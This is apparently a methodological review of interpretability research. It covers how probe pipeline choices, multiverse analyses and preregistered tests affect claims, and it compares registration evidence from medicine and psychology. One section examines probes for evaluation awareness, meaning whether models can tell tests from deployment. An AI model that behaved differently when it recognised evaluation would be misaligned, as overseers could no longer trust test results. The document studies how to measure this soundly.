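Published descriptions of these probes often leave out smaller decisions, such as which layers to include in the maximum, whether to average over tokens that contain only spaces, whether to cut long prompts short, and which characters mark the end of a line. Noël wrote 12 versions of the pipeline that all fitted one published description, and the choice of version accounted for 27.5 per cent of the total variance, more than any other component. Some of that variance affects only comparisons between studies, because a version that raises every score equally doesn't change the order of the models. But allowing for the choice of version also reduced the generalizability coefficient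 from 0.526 to 0.041, so the versions must have changed how the models compared. During Noël's project, saving and reloading a file changed its line endings, which reversed the sign of a main result.

An unstated rule can even create the reported finding. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares circuits from two versions of a model that predicts the next step of a proof, one with 75 per cent of its weights set to zero. A circuit is a small set of a network's components that is enough to preserve its behaviour on a task. Sheng and Fu listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. This gave an overlap of 0.666. However, many heads tied, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which was the same for both versions.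 When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to about 0.028. Most of the apparent similarity came from the numbering, so the original result was largely circular.

A plan to "compare the ten highest-scoring heads" would specify the statistic but not the rule for breaking ties. A researcher is more likely to notice such an omission if she stores the analysis code with the plan and first runs the code on scores shuffled among the heads.

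### A direction with no information about evaluation

Noël also reanalysed two published studies of how evaluation awareness changes with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported a correlation of +0.60 across 15 models, while Manek (2026) found a negative correlation across 11. Both correlations fall within Noël's range, so Noël concludes that wording explains the disagreement. This is weak evidence, because the range covers 96 per cent of possible values and the two studies also tested different models.

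Noël's comparison with a content-free direction is more informative. Manek had built the direction from 204 questions, each in two versions with different answer letters. Noël randomly reversed the difference between the two versions for about half the questions before averaging:

direction = average of sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

This control keeps every other step of the procedure but removes the consistent contrast between evaluation and deployment. Noël ran it 200 times for each of four models with each of two prompt formats. On average, the random directions scored between 70 and 116 per cent of the published scores, and exceeded them in two of the eight cases. Both cases were for Qwen2.5-7B, where the random directions averaged 0.220 and 0.203, compared with a published score of 0.190.

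Random directions score this well partly because the score ignores sign and uses the best layer. The scoring prompts are also easy to tell apart, since the evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier using only word counts separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.993. Prompts that differ this much have activations that differ along many directions, so an arbitrary direction captures some of the difference.

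*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that a probe trained to detect evaluation can respond to prompt format instead. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from chat messages, then had another model rewrite chat messages in benchmark formats without mentioning a test. The probe classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten messages as evaluation. After Devbunova retrained it with both formats in both classes, the figure fell to 7.2 per cent. This drop doesn't show that the new probe detects evaluation. Its informal "evaluation" examples were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, with little to suggest a test, yet it classified all of them correctly, so it may have learned to recognise the dataset.

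The comparison with random directions also depended on the prompt format. Manek's released code contained two formats but no record of which had produced the published scores. For the smallest model, the published score was 2.07 standard deviations above the random directions under one format and 0.18 above them under the other. One model exceeded its null by two standard deviations under the first format, and two other models did so under the second. A plan that specified the null distribution and the threshold but not the format would have left open the result for three of the four models.

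The correlation that Chaudhary and colleagues reported fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 when Noël subtracted what choosing the best layer would produce by chance. Noël did not test it with random directions or other wordings, which would have required the original prompts and runs on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Manek also claimed that the highest-scoring layer shifts with model size. This may be true, but the data are not enough to tell. Several layers scored almost equally well, and resampling the prompts typically moved the best layer across 26 per cent of the network's layers, and in one case across 83 per cent.

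Noël examined a way of measuring whether models can recognise a test, using framings written for the purpose. None of these results shows that models lack that ability. Framings chosen by other researchers might also vary less or more than these did.

Noël's analysis also included choices made after seeing results, which the paper discloses. The first criterion for calling a pair's trend repeatable required the signs to agree across the two halves at least 75 per cent of the time, but they agreed 70 per cent of the time. Noël then required 90 per cent agreement among the steepest quarter of the trends, and those trends met the new criterion. The final version relies instead on the correlation between slopes. Noël had also recommended excluding the first and last layers after seeing that this improved the results. A test on new wordings, with the expected direction fixed beforehand, put the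 effect on the coefficient between −0.283 and +0.244, and Noël withdrew the recommendation.

### Running every defensible analysis

Writing down more details makes a plan easier to follow, but it doesn't show whether the result depends on them. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed running the analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce from the same raw data. For example, three ways of excluding data, two transformations and four codings give 24 datasets and 24 results.

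Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a similar three-step method in *Specification Curve*. The researcher first lists the specifications, or combinations of choices, that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. She then plots the results to show which choices matter. Last, she tests all the specifications jointly, because those that use the same data are not independent. When Simonsohn and colleagues (2020) applied the method to three published findings, one was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

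Committing to hypotheses in advance was not enough to settle the answers in a large brain-imaging study where each team chose its own analysis. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. The teams tested the same nine hypotheses, each about whether a particular brain region showed significant activity. No two teams used the same workflow, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues concluded that this flexibility could substantially affect scientific conclusions. Some of the disagreement may come from the yes-or-no format, since two teams with almost equal estimates can land on opposite sides of a significance threshold.

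Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) applied the multiverse method to circuits in GPT-2 small for identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file the same account. The study varied seven choices, including the search method, the method of removing components, the evaluation metric, the prompt and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Before the main run, Mahale committed the plan to a public repository, along with two draft abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

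Of 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a circuit. Fixed code turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network it mainly lay (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was. If n_c specifications gave statement c and N gave any statement, the chance that two randomly chosen specifications disagreed was

flip rate = 1 − [sum over c of n_c(n_c − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

| Pairs compared | Share with different statements |
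|---|---|
| All specifications | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

The most common statement, from 41 per cent of the specifications, described a large circuit in the early layers. The next most common, from 28 per cent, described a small circuit in the late layers. All the rates in the table exceed the 20 per cent threshold for instability that Mahale had set.

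Mahale gave every combination equal weight, but analysts often use the same defaults, so the 73.2 per cent figure is not the chance that two real analysts would disagree. The threshold for including connections also rejected far more circuits under some metrics than others, so one of the four metrics supplied 52 per cent of the surviving circuits. The 27.1 per cent figure is better evidence of real disagreement because differences in size cannot produce it, but it comes from only one small model and one task.

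Mahale's plan called for a misleading comparison, between discovered and random circuits of all sizes combined. The discovered circuits were less consistent on this comparison, with a flip rate of 73.2 per cent against 67.7 for the random ones, but more consistent when compared at equal sizes. The largest random circuits touch every component and so always give the same statement, which lowers the combined flip rate for random circuits. Mahale reports both comparisons and explains why the planned one is misleading.

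Choosing the circuit that best reproduces the model's behaviour does not always resolve such disagreements. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, changed two settings of a circuit search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One combination produced a circuit with 28 connections and the other produced one with 10, with only three connections in common. The circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 19 and 20 per cent of inputs, so accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer either circuit.

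A multiverse can also mislead if its list of analyses is poor. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that the method assumes every pipeline is correct, so a few bad ones can make a sound result look fragile. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns that a researcher can also produce the answer she wants by adding or omitting options, and proposes asking other people to suggest the options.

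### When to fix a choice and when to report them all

The truth researcher should fix an option if her claim is about that option or if she can explain beforehand why the alternatives are worse. If she wants a monitor for chat messages, she should test statements in the chat format, because results in other formats would be relevant to a different question. She should also fix technical details such as line endings and tie-breaking by storing the code that handles them. If her pilot shows that one of these details changes the result, she should either justify her choice or vary that detail.

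She should vary an option if her claim doesn't mention it and she has no good reason to prefer one version. For example, the full stop shouldn't affect a claim that a model represents truth, nor should one researcher's description of an evaluation affect a ranking of models. Noël's results suggest varying the wording first when comparing models, because it can change their ranking.

If she plans to report every version, she also needs to commit in advance to how she will summarise the results, or she could highlight the favourable ones. Suppose she writes her statements in six sentence templates, each with and without a full stop. She fits a probe for each of the 12 versions, using her existing rule for choosing the layer, and her test statistic is the median of their 12 AUROCs on the chemistry statements. For the null distribution, she swaps the labels within each chemistry pair, makes the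 same swap in all 12 versions and recomputes the median. Because this is one confirmatory test, she doesn't need to correct for having 12 versions.

The median can be good even when some versions fail, so she could also require at least ten of the 12 AUROCs to reach 0.60, and commit to publishing all of them. If two templates do badly, readers can see which ones and narrow the claim. She still has 100 chemistry pairs rather than 1,200 observations, and only six templates from which to generalise to new ones. Asking other people to write the templates would make them more representative of the wordings that researchers use.

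Running more versions of a probe often takes little compute. Noël's main experiments on ten models took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Where each run takes a lot of compute, a researcher can name one primary version and a few alternatives in the plan and promise to report them all. If she can run only one version, she should specify it in her claim, for example by saying that truth is readable at the final full stop of short statements written in one template.

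## Three committed tests from plan to verdict

In three papers from late 2026, researchers committed to tests of probes or subspaces and then published unfavorable or inconclusive verdicts. They also described what they tried next, so readers can compare each verdict with the conclusion that looser rules would have allowed.

### Looking for the path a model rejects

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether the activations of Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, contain information about the path it will reject when the model is about to choose between two actions. The choice itself was easy to decode with linear probes, which reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00. The rejected path is harder to decode because it never appears in the model's output.

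Sion built the test from small graphs, or "worlds". In each, action A leads along one chain of arbitrarily labeled states and action B along another, and each chain ends in a reward. The prompt lists the rules and rewards, and the model answers A or B. A separate program works out the best action and every state on both paths.

The first target was the last state on the rejected path. Before measuring any activations, Sion found that in all 300 pilot worlds it was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt. Sion therefore switched the target to the second state on the rejected path in four-step worlds. Each world came in two versions with the same best action but different rejected paths, and the probe had to pick the target from six candidates in each version. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were right, so random guessing would succeed 1/36 of the time, or 0.028.

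The plan also required a model that could do the task. A smaller model got 9 of 16 two-step worlds right, below the 70 per cent minimum, so Sion dropped it. Gemma got all 60 two-step worlds right and 48 of 60 four-step ones.

For each candidate label c, the probe computed a score

s(c) = zᵀ M e(c)

where z is the activation just before the answer, M is a fitted matrix of low rank, and e(c) is the average of the model's input vectors for the tokens in the label. Sion fitted 408 versions on 4,800 development worlds, varying the layer, the rank, the regularisation and the random seed. The best configuration scored only 0.030, while a baseline that used the text and the model's choice scored 0.156. Sion could have changed the probe at this point, but the plan did not allow it. Sion froze the probe and evaluated it once on 4,800 locked worlds, which supplied 293 usable pairs.

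To succeed, the probe had to beat each of four baselines, with the whole 95 per cent interval for each difference above zero. Because the probe had to pass every test, this rule needs no correction for multiple tests.

| Baseline | Explanation it represents | Baseline accuracy | Probe minus baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt's average input vector | The words alone are enough | 0.000 | +0.020 (0.007 to 0.038) |
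| Probe fitted on permuted targets | The probe memorises | 0.020 | 0.000 (−0.021 to 0.020) |
| Seven text features and the model's choice | The text contains shortcuts | 0.195 | −0.174 (−0.220 to −0.129) |
| Probes for four other states, leaving two candidates | The target follows by elimination | about 0.020 | +0.001 (−0.016 to 0.020) |

The probe scored 0.020, or six pairs out of 293. It beat only the first baseline, so the hypothesis failed.

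Even that one success means little, because the first baseline got no pairs right, while random guessing would get about eight. The baseline probably failed because averaging the prompt's vectors discards word order, which makes the two worlds in a pair look almost the same. It then gives the same answer for both, and cannot be right both times if the target has changed. Without the commitment to all four comparisons, Sion could have reported only that the probe beat a word-based baseline, with an interval that excluded zero. Comparing the probe with chance would also have been too easy a test, because a score of 0.15 would be five times the chance rate and still below that of the text features.

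The failure could mean either that the rejected path was not readable from the activations or that the probe was unable to read it. Sion investigated this on the development worlds and labelled the work exploratory. The frozen probe could not identify even labels given explicitly in the prompt, such as the first state on the chosen path. Its input vectors for the labels came from outside the prompt, so they contained no information about a label's place in the graph.

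Sion then replaced those vectors with activations from the point where each label appears in the prompt, and accuracy on pairs rose to 0.688. Without a committed test, readers would probably have seen this number and concluded that Gemma represents the path it rejects. But each world has only two states at the second step, one on each path, and a control that identified the state on the chosen path and picked the other scored 0.818. The new probe's score could therefore come entirely from information about the chosen path. The committed test did include an elimination baseline, but it also scored about 0.020, probably because its probes decoded labels as poorly as the main probe did.

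In a third design, the rejected path forked. One branch led to a reward and the other to a dead end, with these outcomes swapped in the paired world. The candidates appeared in the prompt before the first changed word, so their activations were identical in both worlds. A method that uses only those activations and the model's choice must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is right in exactly one of them.

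Sion first planned to compare the fraction of pairs with both answers right with 0.25. That baseline assumes the two predictions are independent. A probe that always gives opposite answers in the two worlds, but is at chance on which answer goes with which world, gets both right half the time and both wrong half the time. In simulations of this case, the rule gave a false positive every time. Sion noticed the problem before collecting the new activations and switched to comparing the fraction of single worlds answered correctly with 0.50, using a test that treated each family of related worlds as one unit.

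This time, the plan also required evidence that the probe worked: an accuracy of at least 0.80 at identifying the first state on the chosen path. On the first dataset it reached 0.399, so Sion called the result for the rejected path inconclusive. With more data and a different layer, it reached 0.886, and its accuracy at identifying how the chosen path continued was 0.756. For the rejected path it scored 0.521, with an interval from 0.480 to 0.557 and p = 0.18.

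This exploratory result is better evidence than the committed test because its probe had passed a check that the first probe would have failed. It still cannot rule out a small effect. Sion estimated that a confirmatory test with 600 families would have only about 35 per cent power to detect an advantage of 0.02, and decided not to run one. Sion also excluded worlds where Gemma chose wrongly, so the results don't apply to them.

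### Removing a subspace that a probe can read

Sion tested only whether information was readable. Gokul and Meher (2026), in *ORION*, also committed to testing whether a network needed the subspace in which a probe had found the information. They trained small transformers, mostly with 11 million parameters, to work out the result of folding a sheet of paper or shifting the rows and columns of a grid. Their method, ORION, also trained extra outputs of the network to report the exact state of the paper or grid after each step. The training problems had one to four steps, and the harder test problems had five to eight.

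Gokul and Meher predicted that this extra training would separate the directions the network uses to carry out the steps from those it uses to produce the answer. If so, removing the rank-8 subspace found by a probe for the state should reduce accuracy more than removing a random rank-8 subspace. The intact network answered 88.2% of the paper-folding problems exactly right.

| Subspace removed from the final layer | Loss of accuracy |
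|---|---|
| The probe's rank-8 subspace | 0.000 |
| A random rank-8 subspace | 0.005 |
| The top eight principal components | 0.150 |

The prediction failed. Removing eight principal components at this layer did damage, so the intervention was not too weak to affect anything. They are a generous comparison, though, because they contain far more of the variance than a random subspace does.

A probe can detect information that the network does not use. In the three-unit network from the earlier distributed alignment search example, the first unit varies with the input x but does not affect the output. More generally, if the output is r · h, removing a direction w of length one subtracts (r · w)(w · h) from it. This term is zero whenever r and w are perpendicular, however well w · h predicts the property.

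The same example shows how the network could still use the state despite this result. The three-unit network uses x, but it reads a second copy from its third unit. Gokul and Meher also intervened only at the final layer, where the network may already have finished using the state. Their verdict is therefore that the network did not need these eight directions at this layer.

Without the committed comparison, the evidence for Gokul and Meher's mechanism would have looked good. At five steps, one more than in training, the extra outputs of the best network still gave the exact answer in 63 to 67 per cent of cases and an exact map of the occupied positions in 85 per cent. A reader could easily have inferred that the network worked through the problem in a separate subspace for the state. They kept their diagram of that mechanism in the appendix, where they say their measurements refute it.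 They had also predicted that the extra training would compress the representation into fewer dimensions, but most of their measures of dimensionality rose.

They replaced the failed hypothesis with a weaker one, that the extra training keeps activations on a steadier course from step to step. They measured how far activations move at each step, in units of their normal spread. The other factor in their experiment was rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding how far apart tokens are.

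| Training | Movement per step | Accuracy on paper-folding with five to eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.18 | 0.021 |
| ORION only | 0.45 | 0.026 |
| Rotary embeddings only | 1.36 | 0.651 |
| Both | 0.44 | 0.667 |

ORION reduces the movement, but accuracy is only weakly related to movement. The network trained with ORION alone shows little movement and fails, while the one with rotary embeddings alone shows the most movement and performs almost as well as the best network. Reduced movement may explain the small gain from adding ORION to rotary embeddings, but it cannot explain most of the improvement on longer problems.

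An abstract can also contradict the verdict of a committed test. One control scrambled the layout of the state that the network had to report but kept all the information. Gokul and Meher had written that if this control matched ORION, the exact layout would be irrelevant. In the abstract, they say the controls confirm that the layout matters. On the hardest grid problems, which combined larger grids with more steps, the control scored 0.034 and ORION with rotary embeddings scored 0.225. But they had trained all the controls without rotary embeddings, and ORION without them scored only 0.038. A network with rotary embeddings but without ORION scored 0.224. In the appendix, they acknowledge that the control matches ORION when both encode position in the same way, so the claim about layout failed by their own criterion.

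A third test had no clear verdict. Gokul and Meher edited activations towards the state of a different program and checked whether the network gave that program's answer. It did so in 0 of 200 attempts, both with and without the extra training. This puts the success rate below about 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but it does not explain the failures. The network might not use the state in that form, or the edits might have been too small, at the wrong layer or in the wrong directions.

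They rightly made no claim from this test, because they had no edit known to work. They could have replaced the whole activation with one from the other program. If that had changed the answer and the smaller edit had not, the edited directions would have been insufficient. If neither had worked, the problem would have been where they edited or how.

### Grading analyses by when their rules were fixed

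In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) asked whether language models compute intermediate values that they never write down. Much of the work used Ouro-1.4B, a "looped" model that passes its activations through the same layers up to four times. Some researchers hope that the extra loops act as hidden reasoning. An appendix lists more than 60 analyses, each with its outcome and a label for how much Merin had decided beforehand.

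| Label | What Merin had fixed | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistered | Thresholds and possible verdicts, in a commit before the run | Accuracy gain on reworded problems | Unclear |
| Exploratory | In some cases a decision rule in the code, but no frozen plan | Minimal pairs in Ouro-1.4B | A copied digit is present |
| Post hoc, rule before running | How to read the result | First measurement of the digit's overlap with other variation | Other variation swamps the digit |
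| Post hoc, no rule | Nothing | Comparing a + b with a − b in two finished studies | a + b is easier to read |
| Pilot | No decision rule | Finding where a model uses a country's name to recall its capital | Chose the design of a later test |

Merin made these commits in a private repository and pushed nearly all of them to GitHub before the runs, but could not recover the time of the first run for five studies. This record is stronger than a local file but weaker than a public registry.

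The labels also show when a threshold moved. In Merin's first study of an unwritten sum, the sum was more readable than the best alternative by 0.118, short of the preregistered 0.15. For the second study, Merin preregistered a threshold of 0.025, and the margin of 0.075 passed. According to the appendix, Merin set the second threshold after the first result, and the new margin would have failed the old threshold. A reader who saw only "preregistered" and "passed" would think the second study had met a standard that the first narrowly missed. Merin had also added stricter controls, so some reduction was reasonable, but a sixfold cut makes the pass much less impressive.

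### A bar that left the result unclear

The accuracy test came before any probing. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, Ouro's accuracy rose from 6.5 per cent after one loop to 23.0 per cent after four, a gain of 16.5 points. The model might have memorised published problems, so Merin also tested versions with new names and numbers. The preregistered threshold for these versions was half the original gain, or 8.25 points. Accuracy on them rose by 6.4 points, with an interval from 3.4 to 10.0, and Merin called the result unclear.

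Without the bar, a researcher could have used the same result to claim either that the gain carries over to new problems, because the interval excludes zero, or that most of the original gain came from memory, because the new gain is less than half as large.

The bar was a poor match for the question because Merin had taken it from a different set of problems. On the 100 original problems behind the reworded versions, accuracy rose from 10.0 to 18.0 per cent, so the reworded versions had to gain more than the 8.0 points their originals gained to meet the bar. They kept about 80 per cent of the originals' gain, although 100 problems are too few to measure this well, and a larger set of 4,200 variants gained only 4.0 points. The verdict of "unclear" does not settle how much the model had memorised.

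### A probe that missed a digit in the question

Merin's first probing study looked for intermediate values at the last token of the prompt. As a sanity check, the plan also required the same probe to read the last digit of the largest number in the question. The probe scored 40.8 per cent on this check, exactly what it would have scored by always guessing the most common digit. Merin classed the study as unscorable because the probe could not read even a digit printed in the question. Without the check, a reader would probably have taken the probe's failure to find intermediate values as evidence that Ouro does not compute them.

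Was the digit missing from the activation, or just hard to read? Merin used minimal pairs to find out. For each of 77 questions, Merin chose one or two numbers and wrote ten copies that differed only in that number's last digit. For each family of ten, Merin subtracted the average activation:

centred activation = h(question, digit) − average of h(question, digit) over the ten digits

Centring removes whatever the ten copies share. A probe on the centred activations identified the digit in 92 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 15 to 23 per cent for the ordinary probe on the same questions and 10 per cent by chance. More data helped the ordinary probe, but the best one on any of four models reached only 52 per cent after about 45,000 training questions.

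The ten copies will always differ somewhat, because changing the input changes the activations. The probe's success on kinds of question it was not trained on is more informative, because it means the digit must leave a similar trace in different questions. The method cannot read a digit from a single new prompt, because it needs the other copies.

The minimal-pair tests on Ouro-1.4B were exploratory, so Merin preregistered a replication on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a standard model without loops. To pass, the centred probe had to average at least 0.80 and the ordinary probe had to stay at or below 0.30. The centred probe averaged 0.88, and the ordinary probe never exceeded 0.14. On a larger Ouro model, the centred probe averaged 0.79, and Merin called that result mixed.

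Successful probes are also hard to interpret. Merin added an irrelevant sentence to the questions, and the centred probe could recover a number or a colour from that sentence almost perfectly. If information about irrelevant words reaches the last token, information about the numbers a and b does too, and a probe that predicts a + b may be adding them itself.

### How a null changed the explanation

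Merin then asked why the ordinary probe missed a digit that was present. The digit might lie along directions in which activations already vary a lot from question to question. Merin measured this as

overlap = variance between questions per dimension in the digit's subspace / average variance per dimension

A random subspace has an expected overlap of 1. The digit's subspace had an overlap of 6.5 to 11.7 in Ouro-1.4B and 15 to 24 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Compared with that random baseline, the digit seems to sit in unusually crowded directions, which would explain why the probe failed.

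Merin next shuffled the digit labels within each family and refitted the subspace. The digit's overlap was 0.83 times the shuffled value in Ouro and 1.01 times in Qwen. The crowding was therefore not specific to the digit, since any change to a question tends to move the activation along directions that already vary a lot. In a preregistered test on Qwen, the overlap was 0.89 times the digit's when a random word replaced the digit, and 1.07 times when random noise was added to the digit's input vector.

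The changes differed much more in size. Within its own subspace, the digit's signal was 0.0009 to 0.0037 of the surrounding variation, compared with 0.011 to 0.205 for the random word. The ordinary probe read the word in 24 to 74 per cent of cases and the digit in 12 to 14 per cent. Merin concluded that the digit is hard to read because its trace is small. The overlap was the same as before, but Merin now compared it with a different value. The explanation does not hold everywhere, because in the larger Ouro model the random word also fell in less crowded directions.

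### A committed test that missed a known value

To separate computing a sum from copying its parts, Merin wrote twin word problems. In one, a girl with a stickers receives b more and uses c, so the answer is a + b − c. In the other, someone takes b of her stickers. If Ouro computes the first step, a + b should be easier to read in the first problem and a − b in the second. Merin called these two advantages D₊ and D₋ and averaged them:

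I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

A general preference for sums raises one and lowers the other, so it cancels. The preregistered threshold was 0.05. Just before Ouro wrote the last digit of its answer, the value of I was 0.157, with an interval from 0.141 to 0.172, and the verdict was that the activations follow the operation.

Merin later ran the same test on a case with a known answer, using Qwen2.5-7B one token before it wrote an intermediate value. The statistic I was only 0.017, so the test missed a value that the model was about to write. Even random functions of the two inputs could be read there with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00, so the correct one could not stand out. In Ouro's case, artificial activations that mixed the inputs without computing either result gave an I of up to 0.14. The commitment had stopped Merin from adjusting the threshold, but it could not reveal that the statistic was bad.

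Merin replaced accuracy with the share of variance that each value explained, and tested the new statistic on fresh examples before applying it to Ouro. Merin had to replace one of these examples because the model was not accurate enough, and chose the replacement after seeing the other results. Ouro passed again, with a ratio of 0.63 against a threshold of 0.30, although a + b explained less than 1 per cent of the remaining variance.

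The result still does not show that Ouro computes a + b first. Since a + b equals the answer plus c, the same signal would appear if the model found the answer some other way and its activations mixed that answer with a copy of c. Merin also swapped in the a + b component from another problem. This changed the answer to the predicted digit in about 4 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random subspace and 91 per cent for the equivalent swap of the answer's component. Under the preregistered rule, this meant that Ouro did not use a + b, but that rule relied on a comparison with a − b that Merin later found to be weak. The result is unclear when compared with the random subspace alone, and Merin leaves open whether Ouro uses a + b.

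## Whether advance commitment makes findings more reliable

Sion, Gokul and Meher, and Merin all published conclusions that they could have softened under looser rules. Their papers cannot show how often committing in advance changes what researchers report, because nobody ran the same studies without a commitment. Researchers in medicine and psychology have used registration for longer and have compared registered studies with unregistered ones.

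### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8 per cent) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

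Registration requires investigators to name a main outcome, so they cannot measure several and then choose the most successful as the main one. Twelve of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If their investigators had been free to make that the main outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56 per cent) would have counted as successes, close to the earlier rate.

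But registration began for all the trials in the same year, so comparing registered with unregistered trials is the same as comparing later with earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin accept that they cannot infer a cause. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less room to improve results, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin found less support for other explanations. For example, investigators compared treatments with a placebo about equally often in both periods.

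Their tables also show that investigators changed what they measured. Sixteen of the 30 earlier trials had a main outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or other clinical events, the number with a benefit still dropped from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the change in outcomes does not explain the overall fall.

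The registration dates are a bigger problem because Kaplan and Irvin recorded whether investigators had registered before publication, which could still be after they had seen results. Twelve of the 25 later trials received funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so their investigators cannot have registered an outcome there at the start.

### Registered reports and ordinary preregistration

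In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported 44 per cent of the hypotheses in the registered reports and 96 per cent in the ordinary papers.

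If researchers reported every test honestly, the share of positive results would be

share positive = π × power + (1 − π) × α

where π is the share of hypotheses that are true and α is the false-positive rate. With 80 per cent power, this could not exceed 80 per cent even if every hypothesis were true. The ordinary papers must therefore have had unusually high power or some form of selection. A rate of 44 per cent is what one would expect if about half the hypotheses were true.

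However, the selection may have happened at publication rather than in the analysis. Suppose researchers test honestly, get positive results 44 per cent of the time, and publish all of those but only one in 30 of the negative ones. Then 96 per cent of published results will be positive. Registered reports prevent both selective publication and flexible analysis, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Researchers may also use registered reports for riskier hypotheses.

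van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, looked at ordinary preregistration alone. They matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with unregistered ones on related topics from the same years, and left out registered reports. The share of positive results was 69 per cent in the preregistered studies and 68 per cent in the others. Their 99 per cent interval is wide enough to allow a preregistered rate anywhere from about 55 to 79 per cent, so they could have missed a moderate reduction.

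The two groups also differed in sample size, with a median of 216 in the preregistered studies and 116 in the others. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could hide a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result. Researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful anyway. Van den Akker and colleagues counted results differently in the two groups. They took one result per registered hypothesis from the preregistered studies, but every result that was not a check or labelled exploratory from the others. The second method includes minor tests, which probably fail more often than the main ones.

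Two earlier comparisons grouped registered reports with ordinary preregistrations. Schäfer and Schwarz found rates of positive results of 64 per cent with a plan and 79 per cent without, and Toth and colleagues found 48 and 66 per cent respectively. The results fit the idea that guaranteed publication matters more than the plan itself, but the studies counted hypotheses too differently to establish this.

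A lower rate of positive results does not prove that findings are more reliable, since researchers with worse ideas would also get fewer positive results. The rate is more informative when the truth is fairly clear. If psychic abilities do not exist, honest tests of them should give positive results only at about the rate set by the significance level. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* began reviewing study plans before data collection in the 1970s. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, compared the journal's registered and unregistered studies over 17 years and found what they call circumstantial evidence that the practice reduced questionable research methods.

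Replication is a more direct measure of reliability. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (2023), Protzko and colleagues reported that 86 per cent of replications succeeded when four laboratories used preregistration, large samples and open methods. Even if that figure is accurate, the study could not separate the effect of preregistration from that of large samples. The journal retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the researchers had not preregistered the analyses behind the main claim, although they had stated in the paper that they had.

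### Whether researchers keep to their plans

A plan protects readers only if researchers follow it or say where they did not. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked the first papers to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They could not use 11 of the 38 plans, either because they could not tell which document was final or because the plan lacked basic details such as the statistical analysis. In 24 of the remaining 27 studies (89 per cent), the researchers departed from the plan in at least one way they did not fully disclose. Researchers followed the plan in two of the other studies and disclosed every departure in the third.

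Undisclosed departures were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12). Claesen and colleagues did not measure whether the departures favoured the researchers' hypotheses. They counted typing errors as departures, but not cases where the paper was compatible with a vague plan. The figure of 89 per cent therefore measures poor disclosure, and the amount of bias is unknown. In a smaller sample, *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers (28 per cent) had followed their plans or disclosed every departure.

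No published study appears to have made a similar comparison in interpretability or in machine learning more generally. Most of the candidate hypotheses failed the criteria Bugaud set in advance, but there is no group of hypotheses tested without advance commitment to compare them with. Researchers who publish failed plans are also probably more careful than most.

Interpretability researchers could test the effect of advance commitment better than psychologists can, because they can train networks that lack a given property. They could give these networks to teams, randomly assign half the teams to commit to a plan in advance, and count how many in each group claim to have found the property. If the true rates of false claims were 5 per cent with a plan and 30 per cent without, about 35 teams in each group would be enough to detect the difference 80 per cent of the time.

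### The dispute over what a plan can do

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that preregistration cannot make up for a weak theory. A statistical test bears on a theory only if the theory implies the prediction being tested. When that link is weak, either result is compatible with the theory. Preregistration sets the prediction in advance but does not tie it more closely to the theory, so the test remains uninformative about it. There is also little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead researchers to better theories.

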